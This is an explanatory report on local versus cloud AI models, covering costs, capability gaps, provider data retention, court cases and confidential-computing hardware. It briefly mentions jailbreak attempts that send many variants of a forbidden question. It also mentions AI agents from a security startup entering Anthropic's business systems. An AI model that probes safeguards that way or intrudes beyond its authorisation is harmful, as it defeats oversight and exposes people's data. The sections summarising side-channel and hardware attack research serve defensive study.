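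Whether a local model saves money also depends on what it replaces. *The Term "Local LLM" Bundles Two Markets into One* reports that a server with eight data-centre chips pays for itself in 1.15 years if it replaces ordinary per-token billing, but in 22 to 27 years if it replaces 29 monthly subscriptions. Subscriptions to open-weight models can be very cheap for heavy users. Plans at $80 to $100 a month handled a workload of 835 million tokens, mostly input, at 10 to 12 cents per million.

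The owner of the home server, which cost $6,000 to $8,000, estimates that it will take 25 to 33 years to pay for itself because it saves about $20 a month compared with a $200-a-month subscription. That estimate looks too pessimistic. The owner puts electricity at $11 a month, so cancelling the subscription would save $189 a month and pay for the hardware in about three years. A $20 saving makes sense only if most of the cloud spending continues, and the owner does still send difficult tasks to a larger hosted model. However, the $11 covers only the hours when the server is busy, and the server stays on all day, so the full electricity cost would be higher.

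Members of r/LocalLLaMA also disagreed about costs. Lee and colleagues quote one who processed eight billion tokens for $20 of electricity, when the cheapest hosted service would have charged $400. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at its limit for six years to earn back its price against OpenAI's models. Both can be right, because the first figure is possible only for a large batch job, such as sorting a huge collection of documents. At the American electricity rate, $20 runs a 500-watt machine for nine days, so the machine would have to process about 10,000 tokens a second, which it can do only by working on many texts at once.

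### What happened to memory prices

Memory prices rose in 2026, although *Local Models Within Reach* argued in about April that they were returning to normal and that the case for renting was getting weaker every quarter. The market research firm TrendForce tracks the contract prices that large buyers pay for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. It forecast a rise of 90 to 95% for the first quarter (*Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded*, 2026), a further 58 to 63% for the second (*AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*, 2026), and 13 to 18% for the third (*AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26*, 2026). Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a forecast of 10 to 15% for the fourth.

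If all four forecasts were right, contract prices roughly quadrupled within a year. Shop prices don't follow contract prices exactly, but Evertiq reports that higher memory prices were already hurting laptop sales, and that PC makers were fitting smaller disks to keep costs down. Manufacturers were giving priority to servers, so people buying memory to run models at home were competing with data centres for it. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecasts that prices will rise more slowly in the first half of 2027 and by zero to 5% in each of that year's last two quarters, but not fall.

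Cloud companies pay these prices too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and storage chips account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. But a host can spread the cost over many customers and most hours of the day, while the home server's memory was in active use for 3.8 hours out of 24. The same price increase per gigabyte therefore adds far more to the cost per token at home.

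### How far the best open-weight models are behind

People often confuse two gaps in ability. The smaller one, between the best open-weight model and the best closed model, matters mainly to people who rent.

Raschka measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He took an open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first to reach, 93 days earlier. Ergo had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so a figure for a single date can mislead. Earlier open-weight models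 were 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) to 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) behind at release. Raschka notes that developers of closed models may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Other measurements give a similar or larger gap. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests in its own index, found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

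Averages over well-known tests may overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models are four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. This is probably because developers tune open-weight models more closely to public tests, or because the public questions end up in the training data. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's work on the subject, also reports larger gaps in some specialised fields, including about seven months for understanding photos of furniture assembly and six to seven for cybersecurity. People with unusual tasks should therefore test an open-weight model on their own material before they rent it.

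### How far behind a home computer is

Models that fit on a machine a person can buy lag behind the best closed models. In August 2025, Somala and Emberson of Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single top gaming card matched the best closed models from six to twelve months earlier. In July 2025, the small model Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 scored 53 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use, a score that OpenAI's o3-mini had passed six months earlier. But Grok 4, the best closed model available at the time, scored 68, so a six-month lag still meant a large difference in ability.

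At about the same time, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models of any size were about three months behind the closed ones. Subtracting this from home models' lag behind closed models suggests that home models were very roughly three to nine months behind the best open-weight models.

These numbers are only a rough guide to late 2026. Epoch AI's list of its work on open models runs to the end of October 2026 and includes nothing newer on consumer hardware. Somala and Emberson also warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the real lag may be longer. The graphics card in their analysis cost less than $2,500 and now costs more than $5,000. The largest open-weight models have since grown to the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, while a gaming graphics card still holds a model of about 30 billion parameters at 4 bits, with comfortable room for a conversation.

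Small models have still improved a great deal. The owner of the two-card server estimates that models with 27 to 30 billion parameters can handle about 80% of daily agent work, such as programming with a person watching. That is one user's impression, but the post gives a plausible reason why small models fall short on the other 20%. Developers can teach a small model to reason well, but it has limited room to store obscure facts. The post cites a study by Bojie Li, which tested models with 1,400 questions about such facts and found that factual knowledge grows with the logarithm of model size. Each doubling of the parameters adds about the same amount of knowledge, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than six doublings larger than a 32-billion-parameter model.

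For the patient with the hospital letter, this means a local model may explain kidney function very well but get a rare drug wrong. If she can find the drug's official leaflet and add it to her question, the model can use the leaflet instead of relying on its training. But she would have to know she needed the leaflet, and a confident wrong answer gives her no reason to look for it.

### Where people run open-weight models

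Download counts are a poor measure of local use. A company can download a model thousands of times in automated tests, or download it once and serve a million customers. Many people download a model, try it for an evening and delete it. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research finding that Hugging Face users move on as soon as a newer model beats the old one. New models come out often. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, lists major open-weight releases in June, July and August 2026 alone.

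Token counts measure use better, but they mainly cover rented models. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests on to many different hosts. According to *The Term "Local LLM" Bundles Two Markets into One*, it handled 40.48 trillion tokens for Chinese open-weight models in the week of 17 to 23 August 2026, against 9.66 trillion for American models. All of those tokens were processed on someone else's hardware. The home server, which is unusually busy for a private machine, processes about 226 million tokens a day, so matching the Chinese models' traffic on OpenRouter alone would take more than 25,000 such servers.

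OpenRouter's figures show that open-weight models have become very successful as a rented product. They don't show how popular open-weight models are overall, because many customers of closed models go straight to the developer, and OpenRouter attracts programmers who compare prices.

There are almost no reliable figures on local use, because offline use sends no data that anyone could collect and doesn't pass through the routing services that count requests. The owner of the home server says that in a friend's class of 100 non-technical students, four had a computer that could run Qwen3.8-27B. That share may be close to the general public's, but it isn't a guide to programmers. The cheapest way to run that model is to buy a complete used computer for $1,300 to $1,800. Smaller models need much less. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis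 from a model on their phone, without a signal.

*Local Models Within Reach* argues that a business can run a local model inside the part of its network that needs it, so that a customer-service agent physically cannot reach the finance department's systems. The developer who wrote it reports that security chiefs at large companies worry a great deal about giving agents access to their data, but the developer sells a product that addresses this problem. The chiefs' concerns also don't show how many companies have moved their models in-house.

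The word "self-hosted" can also mislead. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic began offering business customers a self-hosted version of its programming tool, Claude Code. The tool's sessions run on the customer's machines, but Anthropic still handles inference, so any text the model processes leaves those machines. Researchers who asked companies only whether they host their own AI tools would count such a customer as a local user.

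### Why people on r/LocalLLaMA run their own models

The study of r/LocalLLaMA offers the most detailed evidence on why people run models on their own hardware. Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts into 56 topics and chose the 23 that were relevant to their questions. From these topics, they analysed 134 much-discussed posts with 2,270 comments. They used 55 of the posts to study what members thought of openness and why they adopted local models, and the other 79 to study how members developed tools together.

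Control was a major motive. One member complained that unannounced changes to a cloud model had broken their work, and another got wildly different answers when asking the same service the same question. Members also cared about privacy. One used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' information on their own machine. Many objected to refusals, and one compared a model with too many safety limits to a dull knife. They wanted models that would write horror stories or erotic role-play, and they saw little danger in giving everyone models without such limits. Cost mattered mostly to people who wanted to experiment without paying more each time or who had very large jobs.

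The software was the main thing that put people off. Members said it was hard to learn, with instructions scattered over many projects, and one asked why installing a model should be any harder than installing a web browser. They found closed models generally did better, especially in languages other than English. Several accepted that a cloud service was cheaper for very long texts.

Members solved many of these problems for each other. When one of them published a promising model, WizardVicunaLM, but could not afford to train larger versions, others donated the computing power. New versions of the programs that run models sometimes could not open older model files, so members settled on a more stable file format. One member also started a separate version of a popular program to keep it reliable. The usefulness of a local copy therefore depends on the volunteers who maintain the software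 that runs it. An owner can avoid incompatible files by not updating that software, but will then miss security fixes.

The study has several weaknesses. The paper gives the sample size as 134 posts in one place and 124 in another. With the second figure it reports 14,813 comments, probably all those written under the posts. One researcher did all the coding, although the team discussed the results. Choosing the posts with the most comments favours subjects that people like to argue about, such as censorship. The researchers also left out posts about particular consumer hardware, so the sample probably understates how much members discussed the cost and trouble of buying it.

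The study's main limitation is that it covers people who had already chosen local models or were interested enough to join a forum about them. People who tried one and went back to ChatGPT had little reason to stay and explain why. The data also end in January 2025, before memory prices rose and before small models became dependable enough for agents. The study is good evidence of what enthusiasts want from a local model, but it can't show how many other people want the same things or would pay $6,000 for them.

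## What a cloud provider can see, keep and be made to hand over

The r/LocalLLaMA member who used a model in therapy kept patients' information on one machine. With a cloud model, the provider would have received all of it. Some conversations aren't kept by providers at all, while others are kept for several years, depending on the account type, the settings and whether the provider's software flags the text. Courts can order providers to keep conversations longer or hand them over, and people with ordinary personal accounts have the least protection against such orders.

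### From the keyboard to the server

A chatbot app can send more than the user types. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists the user's general location, the apps on the phone, contacts, call and message logs, and what is on the screen, depending on the permissions the user has given.

Programs that work with files can send whole documents without an obvious upload. Alan Tillman, defending himself in a trademark case brought by Airbnb, gave OpenAI's programming tool Codex access to Airbnb's confidential files on his computer. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive, but he conceded that Codex had reviewed an expert report. A magistrate judge ruled on 2 December 2026 that giving the tool access counted as submitting the files (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). Tillman had therefore broken a court order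 that required written assurances about deletion and security before any submission. Codex can open a file on the user's machine, but a cloud model can read the contents only once they reach the server.

Encryption hides the text of a conversation in transit, but not the size and timing of the data packets. Most chatbots send an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time as the model writes it, so the packet sizes reveal the token lengths. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used those lengths to reconstruct 29% of an assistant's answers and infer the topic of 55%. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations about one sensitive topic, such as money laundering, across 28 models, assuming 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. For many of the models, their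 software found 5 to 20% of the conversations on the topic and flagged no others. An internet provider or a government could do this without breaking the encryption. Random padding or sending several tokens at once makes the attack less accurate, but neither stops it completely.

Requests may be decrypted on another company's equipment. When customers choose to have requests processed in the United States or Europe, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to decrypt them in that region. Some of the model's intermediate results for a conversation can then stay, encrypted, on the machine that runs the model for up to 24 hours, even if OpenAI has agreed not to keep the customer's prompts.

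### Who reads stored conversations

Software checks most conversations for misuse, and people read some of them. OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may read conversations to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help users or fix faults, to handle legal matters, or, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. The company logs every access.

Google also has people, including contractors, review some Gemini chats. It disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors get them, but this step doesn't remove a name in a pasted hospital letter. Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Switching off the Keep Activity setting stops review aimed at improving Google's products, but reviewers can still read chats to protect Google, its users and the public.

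How much outside review takes place, and whether users have agreed to it, is in dispute. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked a judge to dismiss another privacy suit, arguing that the user had accepted terms under which it may disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). That may be a good legal defence, but people who never read the terms may not know they agreed to this.

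### How long providers keep conversations

The table compares personal accounts in 2026. It draws on Google's notice, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company train on chats? | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the user's settings allow it | Yes, while Keep Activity is on |
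| How long do saved chats last? | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them; up to 5 years for training copies without the user's identity | 18 months, unless the user changes this |
| What happens after deletion? | OpenAI erases them within 30 days, unless it has already removed the user's identity | Anthropic erases them from its storage within 30 days | Google keeps chats that people have reviewed for up to 3 years |
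| What about misuse and security? | OpenAI may keep chats longer | Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to 2 years and their safety scores for up to 7 | Google may keep some data longer |

Anthropic describes training on users' chats as something the user allows, but *Data Deletion Rights and 30-Day Back-End Deletion* by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, describes it as the default. Both can be true if the setting starts switched on. ConductAtlas adds that Anthropic may train on flagged conversations even if the user has opted out. Deleting a chat keeps it out of Claude's future training, but Anthropic doesn't remove it from models it has already trained or from training runs in progress.

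People can also extend these periods without meaning to. When someone rates one of Claude's answers with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic keeps the related data for five years. Feedback on Gemini can include the previous 24 hours of chats. Google keeps what its staff review for up to three years, even if the user had switched off Keep Activity.

ChatGPT and Gemini both offer temporary chats, which the companies don't use for training. Google keeps these for 72 hours, and OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

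Terms for business customers are stricter. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API, which businesses use to connect their own software to its models, unless the customer agrees. It normally keeps abuse-monitoring records for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives 30 days for its API, with the same two-year and seven-year periods for flagged material as for personal accounts.

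Some businesses can get zero data retention from Anthropic or OpenAI, which means the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after processing them. Both companies have to approve the customer first. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety checks, and makes exceptions for legal duties and for fighting misuse. OpenAI's agreement doesn't cover every feature. Files that a customer uploads for repeated use stay on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes them, and anything the model sends to an outside tool falls under that tool's terms.

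### The 2025 order to keep deleted chats

In May 2025 the magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would normally have erased, including deleted and temporary chats, because The New York Times and other news organisations suing it wanted to preserve possible evidence. OpenAI objected that it would have to abandon privacy promises to its users. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, the district judge, Sidney Stein, immediately rejected this objection and pointed out that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings.

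The order applied to Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and to ordinary API customers. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), it did not apply to Enterprise or Edu accounts. It also did not affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no stored data of theirs to preserve.

OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, and Wang confirmed the change in an order of 9 October. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, notes that the news organisations could still access the logs OpenAI had already saved, and that OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts those organisations had flagged. Blankvoort's January 2026 statement that OpenAI had to keep all non-temporary ChatGPT conversations indefinitely was therefore out of date.

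However, OpenAI kept the old data after the duty ended. If the patient had deleted her conversation about the hospital letter on 1 July 2025, OpenAI would normally have erased it by the end of the month. But in late October, the company still held user data from April to September 2025 in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could access. It said it was no longer required to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

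OpenAI fought this order, and later the demand for 20 million conversations in the same litigation, so its customers had a well-funded company arguing for their privacy. It lost on the main points both times, although the first order ended after about four months. It also failed to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations sealed. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found a blanket secrecy request especially inappropriate because the press had already revealed much of the content. OpenAI also invoked the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts when online services may disclose customers' messages, but that argument failed.

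### Warrants and legal privilege

In criminal cases, police can use a warrant to get conversations from the provider or the user. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known case of American investigators using a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify a user from prompts. An undercover agent investigating a child abuse website had learned of two harmless prompts a suspect had written. Investigators had already found the suspect by other means, but the request shows that a harmless prompt can lead police to a person's name, payment details and other conversations.

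In November 2025, FBI agents searched the home of Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, and seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude, without needing Anthropic's help. Heppner had used Claude to work out how he might defend himself against fraud charges. His lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege protected the documents, as it would protect a confidential letter to a lawyer.

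Rakoff (2026), the judge in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected Heppner's claim of attorney-client privilege for three reasons. Claude is not a lawyer. The conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. And Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude, though Rakoff considered this point less clear-cut. Rakoff also held that the work-product rule, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit, did not apply because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. If they had told him to use Claude, he might have had a better argument.

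A local model would have removed only the second reason. It still would not have been a lawyer, Heppner still would have acted on his own initiative, and the FBI still would have found the same papers in his home.

Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, a law firm's survey, counts at least eight rulings in about four months, beginning with *Heppner*. Other American courts have been more protective. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the court called ChatGPT and similar programs "tools, not persons", so using one did not count as showing notes to an opponent. In *Assini v. Hayward*, the court quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a man representing himself.

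Baker Donelson explains the disagreement mainly by who is using the AI. People who represent themselves are preparing their own case, as a lawyer would, whereas Heppner had lawyers and worked without their instructions. That explanation fits most of the cases, but in *Tate Group* the court shielded most of a company representative's ChatGPT conversations because a Texas rule protects more material. The law is unsettled, since no appeal court had reviewed any of these rulings when the firm wrote its survey. Some material gets less protection regardless of who uses the AI. For example, another court ordered an expert witness to hand over the prompts behind her analysis, because opponents may examine an expert's methods.

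Courts are also restricting which AI tools people may use with an opponent's documents. In *Morgan v. V2X*, the court allowed confidential material only in tools whose provider has agreed by contract not to train on or disclose it, and to delete it on request. The court acknowledged that this rules out most free and cheap services, which puts people who can't afford a business account at a disadvantage. A local model has no provider that could train on or disclose the documents, so it might be a cheaper way to address the same concern, if the court accepts it.

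### Breaches

Attackers and mistakes can expose conversations without a court order. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including the text of users' chats.

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours, and had reached salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules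 of Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. The incident is weak evidence about the safety of stored conversations, but it shows that Anthropic's customers also depend on the security of its suppliers.

Large providers can afford better security than almost any household, and a home server left open to the internet may be very easy to break into. But an intruder there gets only one household's conversations, while DeepSeek's mistake exposed many users at once. Deleting old conversations limits the damage in both cases.

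### What a local model removes and what remains

A local model doesn't send the conversation to a provider, so no provider can log it, review it, train on it or be ordered by a court to hand it over. An eavesdropper also has no conversation to analyse on the network. The owner can control most of the privacy risks that remain, but has to know about them.

Many programs for running local models save the chat history on disk. Anyone who seizes or steals the computer may be able to read it unless the owner has encrypted the disk. A court can also order people to produce relevant files from their computers. An automatic backup may copy the history to a cloud service. The program may also send its maker telemetry (reports about crashes and use). These reports don't necessarily include prompts, but the owner has to check the settings or block the program's internet access to be sure.

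When a local model uses web search or other online tools, it sends some data to outside companies. If the patient's model looks up the leaflet for a rare drug, the search company learns the drug's name and her internet address. It doesn't get the hospital letter unless the model copies parts of it into the search. She could download the leaflet herself and add it to the conversation, but the website would still have a record of the download. For complete privacy, she would need a copy already on her computer.

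| | Personal cloud account | Business account with zero retention | Local model without online tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a provider process the text? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the provider keep a copy? | Yes, often until the user deletes it | No, apart from exceptions | No |
| Could the provider's staff read it? | Yes, for the reasons in its terms | Normally no | No |
| What could a court get from the provider? | Whatever it has stored | Account details and the exceptions | Nothing |
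| Could someone find it on the user's device? | Yes, if the user saved a copy or is logged in | Yes, and perhaps in the business's own records | Yes, if the program saves the history |

### How far contracts and zero retention meet the concern

Providers reply that contracts, audits and zero retention let customers use the best models without giving up their data. For large organisations this is often right. The 2025 preservation order, for example, did not affect customers with zero retention. A hospital can also sign an agreement with OpenAI that covers health data under American law. Such customers can sue if the provider breaks its promise, and they have staff to read the terms and check the settings.

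A provider can change those terms quickly. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention terms. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one will work. By default, no employee could read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could read it in certain cases, such as after an automatic system had flagged it, and every access was recorded in a log they could not alter. Customers could keep their old terms only by staying with less capable models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the new models.

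OpenAI then offered an alternative. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, describes a system that looks for misuse across several conversations while the text stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and have their own staff review any warnings.

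Willing's headline overstates how far Anthropic retreated. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days' retention as the default minimum for its newest models, with zero retention available to eligible customers only until the new system was ready. OpenAI's developer terms let it withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, with advance written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read flagged content, although OpenAI said in August that they would not see customers' content even when the system flagged it. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse, whatever the contract, because American law requires it to report them.

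Contracts work well for customers who are large enough to negotiate and can move sensitive work elsewhere if the terms change. These customers still have to trust the provider while it processes their prompts, unless special hardware prevents it from reading them. Audits can support that trust, but an auditor checks systems at particular times and can't watch every request.

Most individuals cannot get such a contract. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes that zero retention doesn't cover ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans. A hospital with zero retention could use OpenAI's model to explain a patient's letter without OpenAI storing the text. If the patient pastes the same letter into her own ChatGPT account, the most she can do to limit storage is use a temporary chat, and OpenAI may still keep a copy for 30 days, or longer if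 a court orders it to.

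## Private cloud inference: hardware that hides prompts from the provider

Some companies now run models on servers built so that even their own staff cannot read what users send. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, Google followed with Private AI Compute in 2025, and Meta built Private Processing for WhatsApp. Ordinary phone owners get this protection without negotiating a contract, but it also prevents the company from reviewing prompts for misuse.

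### How a server proves what it is running

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer where a server can decrypt and process a prompt without exposing it to whoever runs the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains AMD's version, in which the processor encrypts the memory of each protected virtual machine with a separate key. The host's management software can't get that key, and the processor detects any attempt by the host to tamper with the memory.

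The user's device also needs a way to tell a protected server from an ordinary one that imitates it, which attestation provides. When the protected machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if any byte of the software changes. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to secrets set in the factory. The user's device checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software. Until both checks pass, the device sends nothing the server can decrypt.

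### A hospital letter in Apple's system

Suppose the patient selects her hospital letter on a Mac and asks for a summary. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, examined the software on Apple's devices and found that macOS 15.4 did proofreading on the computer but sent summaries to Apple's servers. Their analysis and the company's own account of the design, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, give this sequence:

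1. The Mac proves to Apple's identity service that it is an eligible device and gets a long-lived token. The service signs the token without seeing its contents, so Apple can later recognise a valid token but can't tell whose it is.
2. The Mac exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens. It does so through a relay run by another company, which hides the patient's internet address from Apple.
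3. Apple's load balancer, which spreads work across the data centre, suggests a small group of servers. The Mac accepts only those whose attested fingerprint appears in a public log of approved software.
4. The Mac encrypts the letter with a key, then encrypts that key so that only the accepted servers can recover it. It sends everything through the relay, with a one-time token on the outside and the long-lived token inside.
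5. A gateway checks the one-time token and passes the package on. One of the servers decrypts the letter, runs the model and returns the summary.
6. The server deletes the letter and the summary. Anything left on its disk becomes unreadable at the next restart, because the server creates new disk keys each time and never stores the old ones.

| | Does it know who she is? | Can it read the letter? |
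|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Yes | No |
| Relay company | It sees her internet address | No |
| Load balancer and gateway | No | No |
| Server running the model | Only if the letter names her | Yes, until it has replied |

Apple also left out remote login and general-purpose logging, which administrators normally use, and only measurements that Apple defined in advance can leave the servers. Because the load balancer can't identify the user, an attacker who had broken into one server could not easily steer a chosen person's requests to it.

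Nobody can remove a version of the software from the public log without leaving a trace. However, Apple gave itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind each entry, so outsiders can see at once that a new version exists but may have to wait that long to find out what it does.

Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices follow the published protocol. The model's answers also didn't depend on earlier requests, which is consistent with deletion but can't prove it. Apple has published only part of the source code, and outsiders can't compile it to check that it matches the program Apple runs, so they have to reverse-engineer the finished software. The researchers found that the service accepted some one-time tokens between two and five times. It also didn't check whether a one-time token came from the long-lived token sent with it, although Apple's documentation said it made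 this check. Neither fault revealed anyone's text, but they show that attestation identifies a program without guaranteeing that it works as documented.

### How Google's and Meta's systems differ

Google's system runs its Gemini models on its own AI chips (TPUs). According to The Hacker News (2025), the ordinary processors alongside them rely on AMD's protected memory. For the TPUs, Google describes a hardened platform with security comparable to that of a typical trusted execution environment. A large model runs across many machines, so the servers check each other's attestation before they exchange a user's data.

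The two companies differ most in what outsiders can check. Apple publishes its server software for anyone to inspect. Google had an outside auditor examine the design and, according to its technical brief, is leaving deeper public verification for later. Until then, Google's users depend more than Apple's on the auditor's judgement and on the company not changing the system after the audit.

Since June 2026, Apple has also run part of its system in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA graphics processors and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple still approves all the software and keeps a permanent ledger of every machine. For parts that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation that relies on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple phased in the full protections during a summer preview, so the earliest users did not have all of them.

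Meta built Private Processing to keep an existing promise to WhatsApp users, whose messages are encrypted from one user's phone to another's so that Meta normally can't read them. An ordinary cloud model that summarised unread messages would have let the company read them for the first time. Apple and Google, by contrast, mostly protect text that a conventional AI service would have received anyway.

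### What users still have to trust

Attestation is only as reliable as the manufacturer that made the chip and guards its signing keys. In the original version of Private Cloud Compute, Apple designed the chips, wrote the software on both the Mac and the server, and issued the certificates. A user who thinks Apple is dishonest gains little from having one Apple product check another. Attestation helps mainly because large-scale cheating would leave evidence in software that thousands of outsiders can examine. Requiring a second manufacturer's attestation, as Apple does for Private Cloud Compute at Google, makes a secret bypass even harder.

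Users also have to trust that the protected software has no serious flaws and that the hardware hides its activity well enough. The TDXRay study showed that whoever controls the host can trace patterns in how an Intel-protected machine uses its memory, without opening the server. In its response, also titled *TDXRay*, AMD says that such techniques are already known and that it does not promise that its own protected machines will prevent them. Apple addresses this risk in Google's data centres by including the host's software among the parts it must attest and publish, rather than relying on the hardware barrier alone.

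Physical security matters because the owner of a data centre can open the machines. In 2025 a team at KU Leuven in Belgium extracted sensitive data from protected servers with a device that cost less than 50 euros. Their attack, Battering RAM, needs limited physical access to the server. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke the protections of newer Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing under $1,000. They needed physical access and control of the server's operating system. They extracted attestation signing keys from a fully updated Intel machine. The keys let them pass off an unprotected server as a protected one, including in NVIDIA's checks for AI chips.

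The manufacturers do not regard this as a fault they have to fix. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD says the same in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no countermeasures. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel considers it impossible to change the memory encryption of existing chips with an update. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anybody had used the attack outside research when it was announced in October 2025.

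NVIDIA's AI chips have a related limit, since the text and the model's weights sit unencrypted in the chip's memory. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the chip only controls who may read that memory, although Asad and Grunseid, whose speed tests appear below, describe the data there as encrypted. The memory shares a package with the processor, which makes it much harder to tap than the removable memory that the other attacks targeted.

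How much this matters depends on who owns the data centre. Apple and Google guard theirs, and staff who tampered with a server would risk exposing the whole company. Apple photographs server components at high resolution before sealing each machine, and an outside observer monitors the checks on arrival. A small host that advertises "confidential" AI may have the same chips but no such procedures, and its customers can't see who has physical access to the servers. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify that a machine is in a known data centre, or accept only specific processors. Apple's hardware ledger at Google serves a similar purpose.

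### What the protection costs

Protected hardware is now nearly as fast as ordinary hardware if engineers configure it well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. The protection reduced speed by 1 to 3% with good settings, but could reduce it by 30 to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology, but they report their settings in detail and NVIDIA has published similar results.

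Most of the slowdown comes from the encrypted connections between chips, while the calculations themselves hardly slow down. With protection on, each instruction from the main processor to the graphics chip took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a test that sent 181 instructions separately for each step of text generation, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software sent the whole step as one package, protection made it take only 4% longer.

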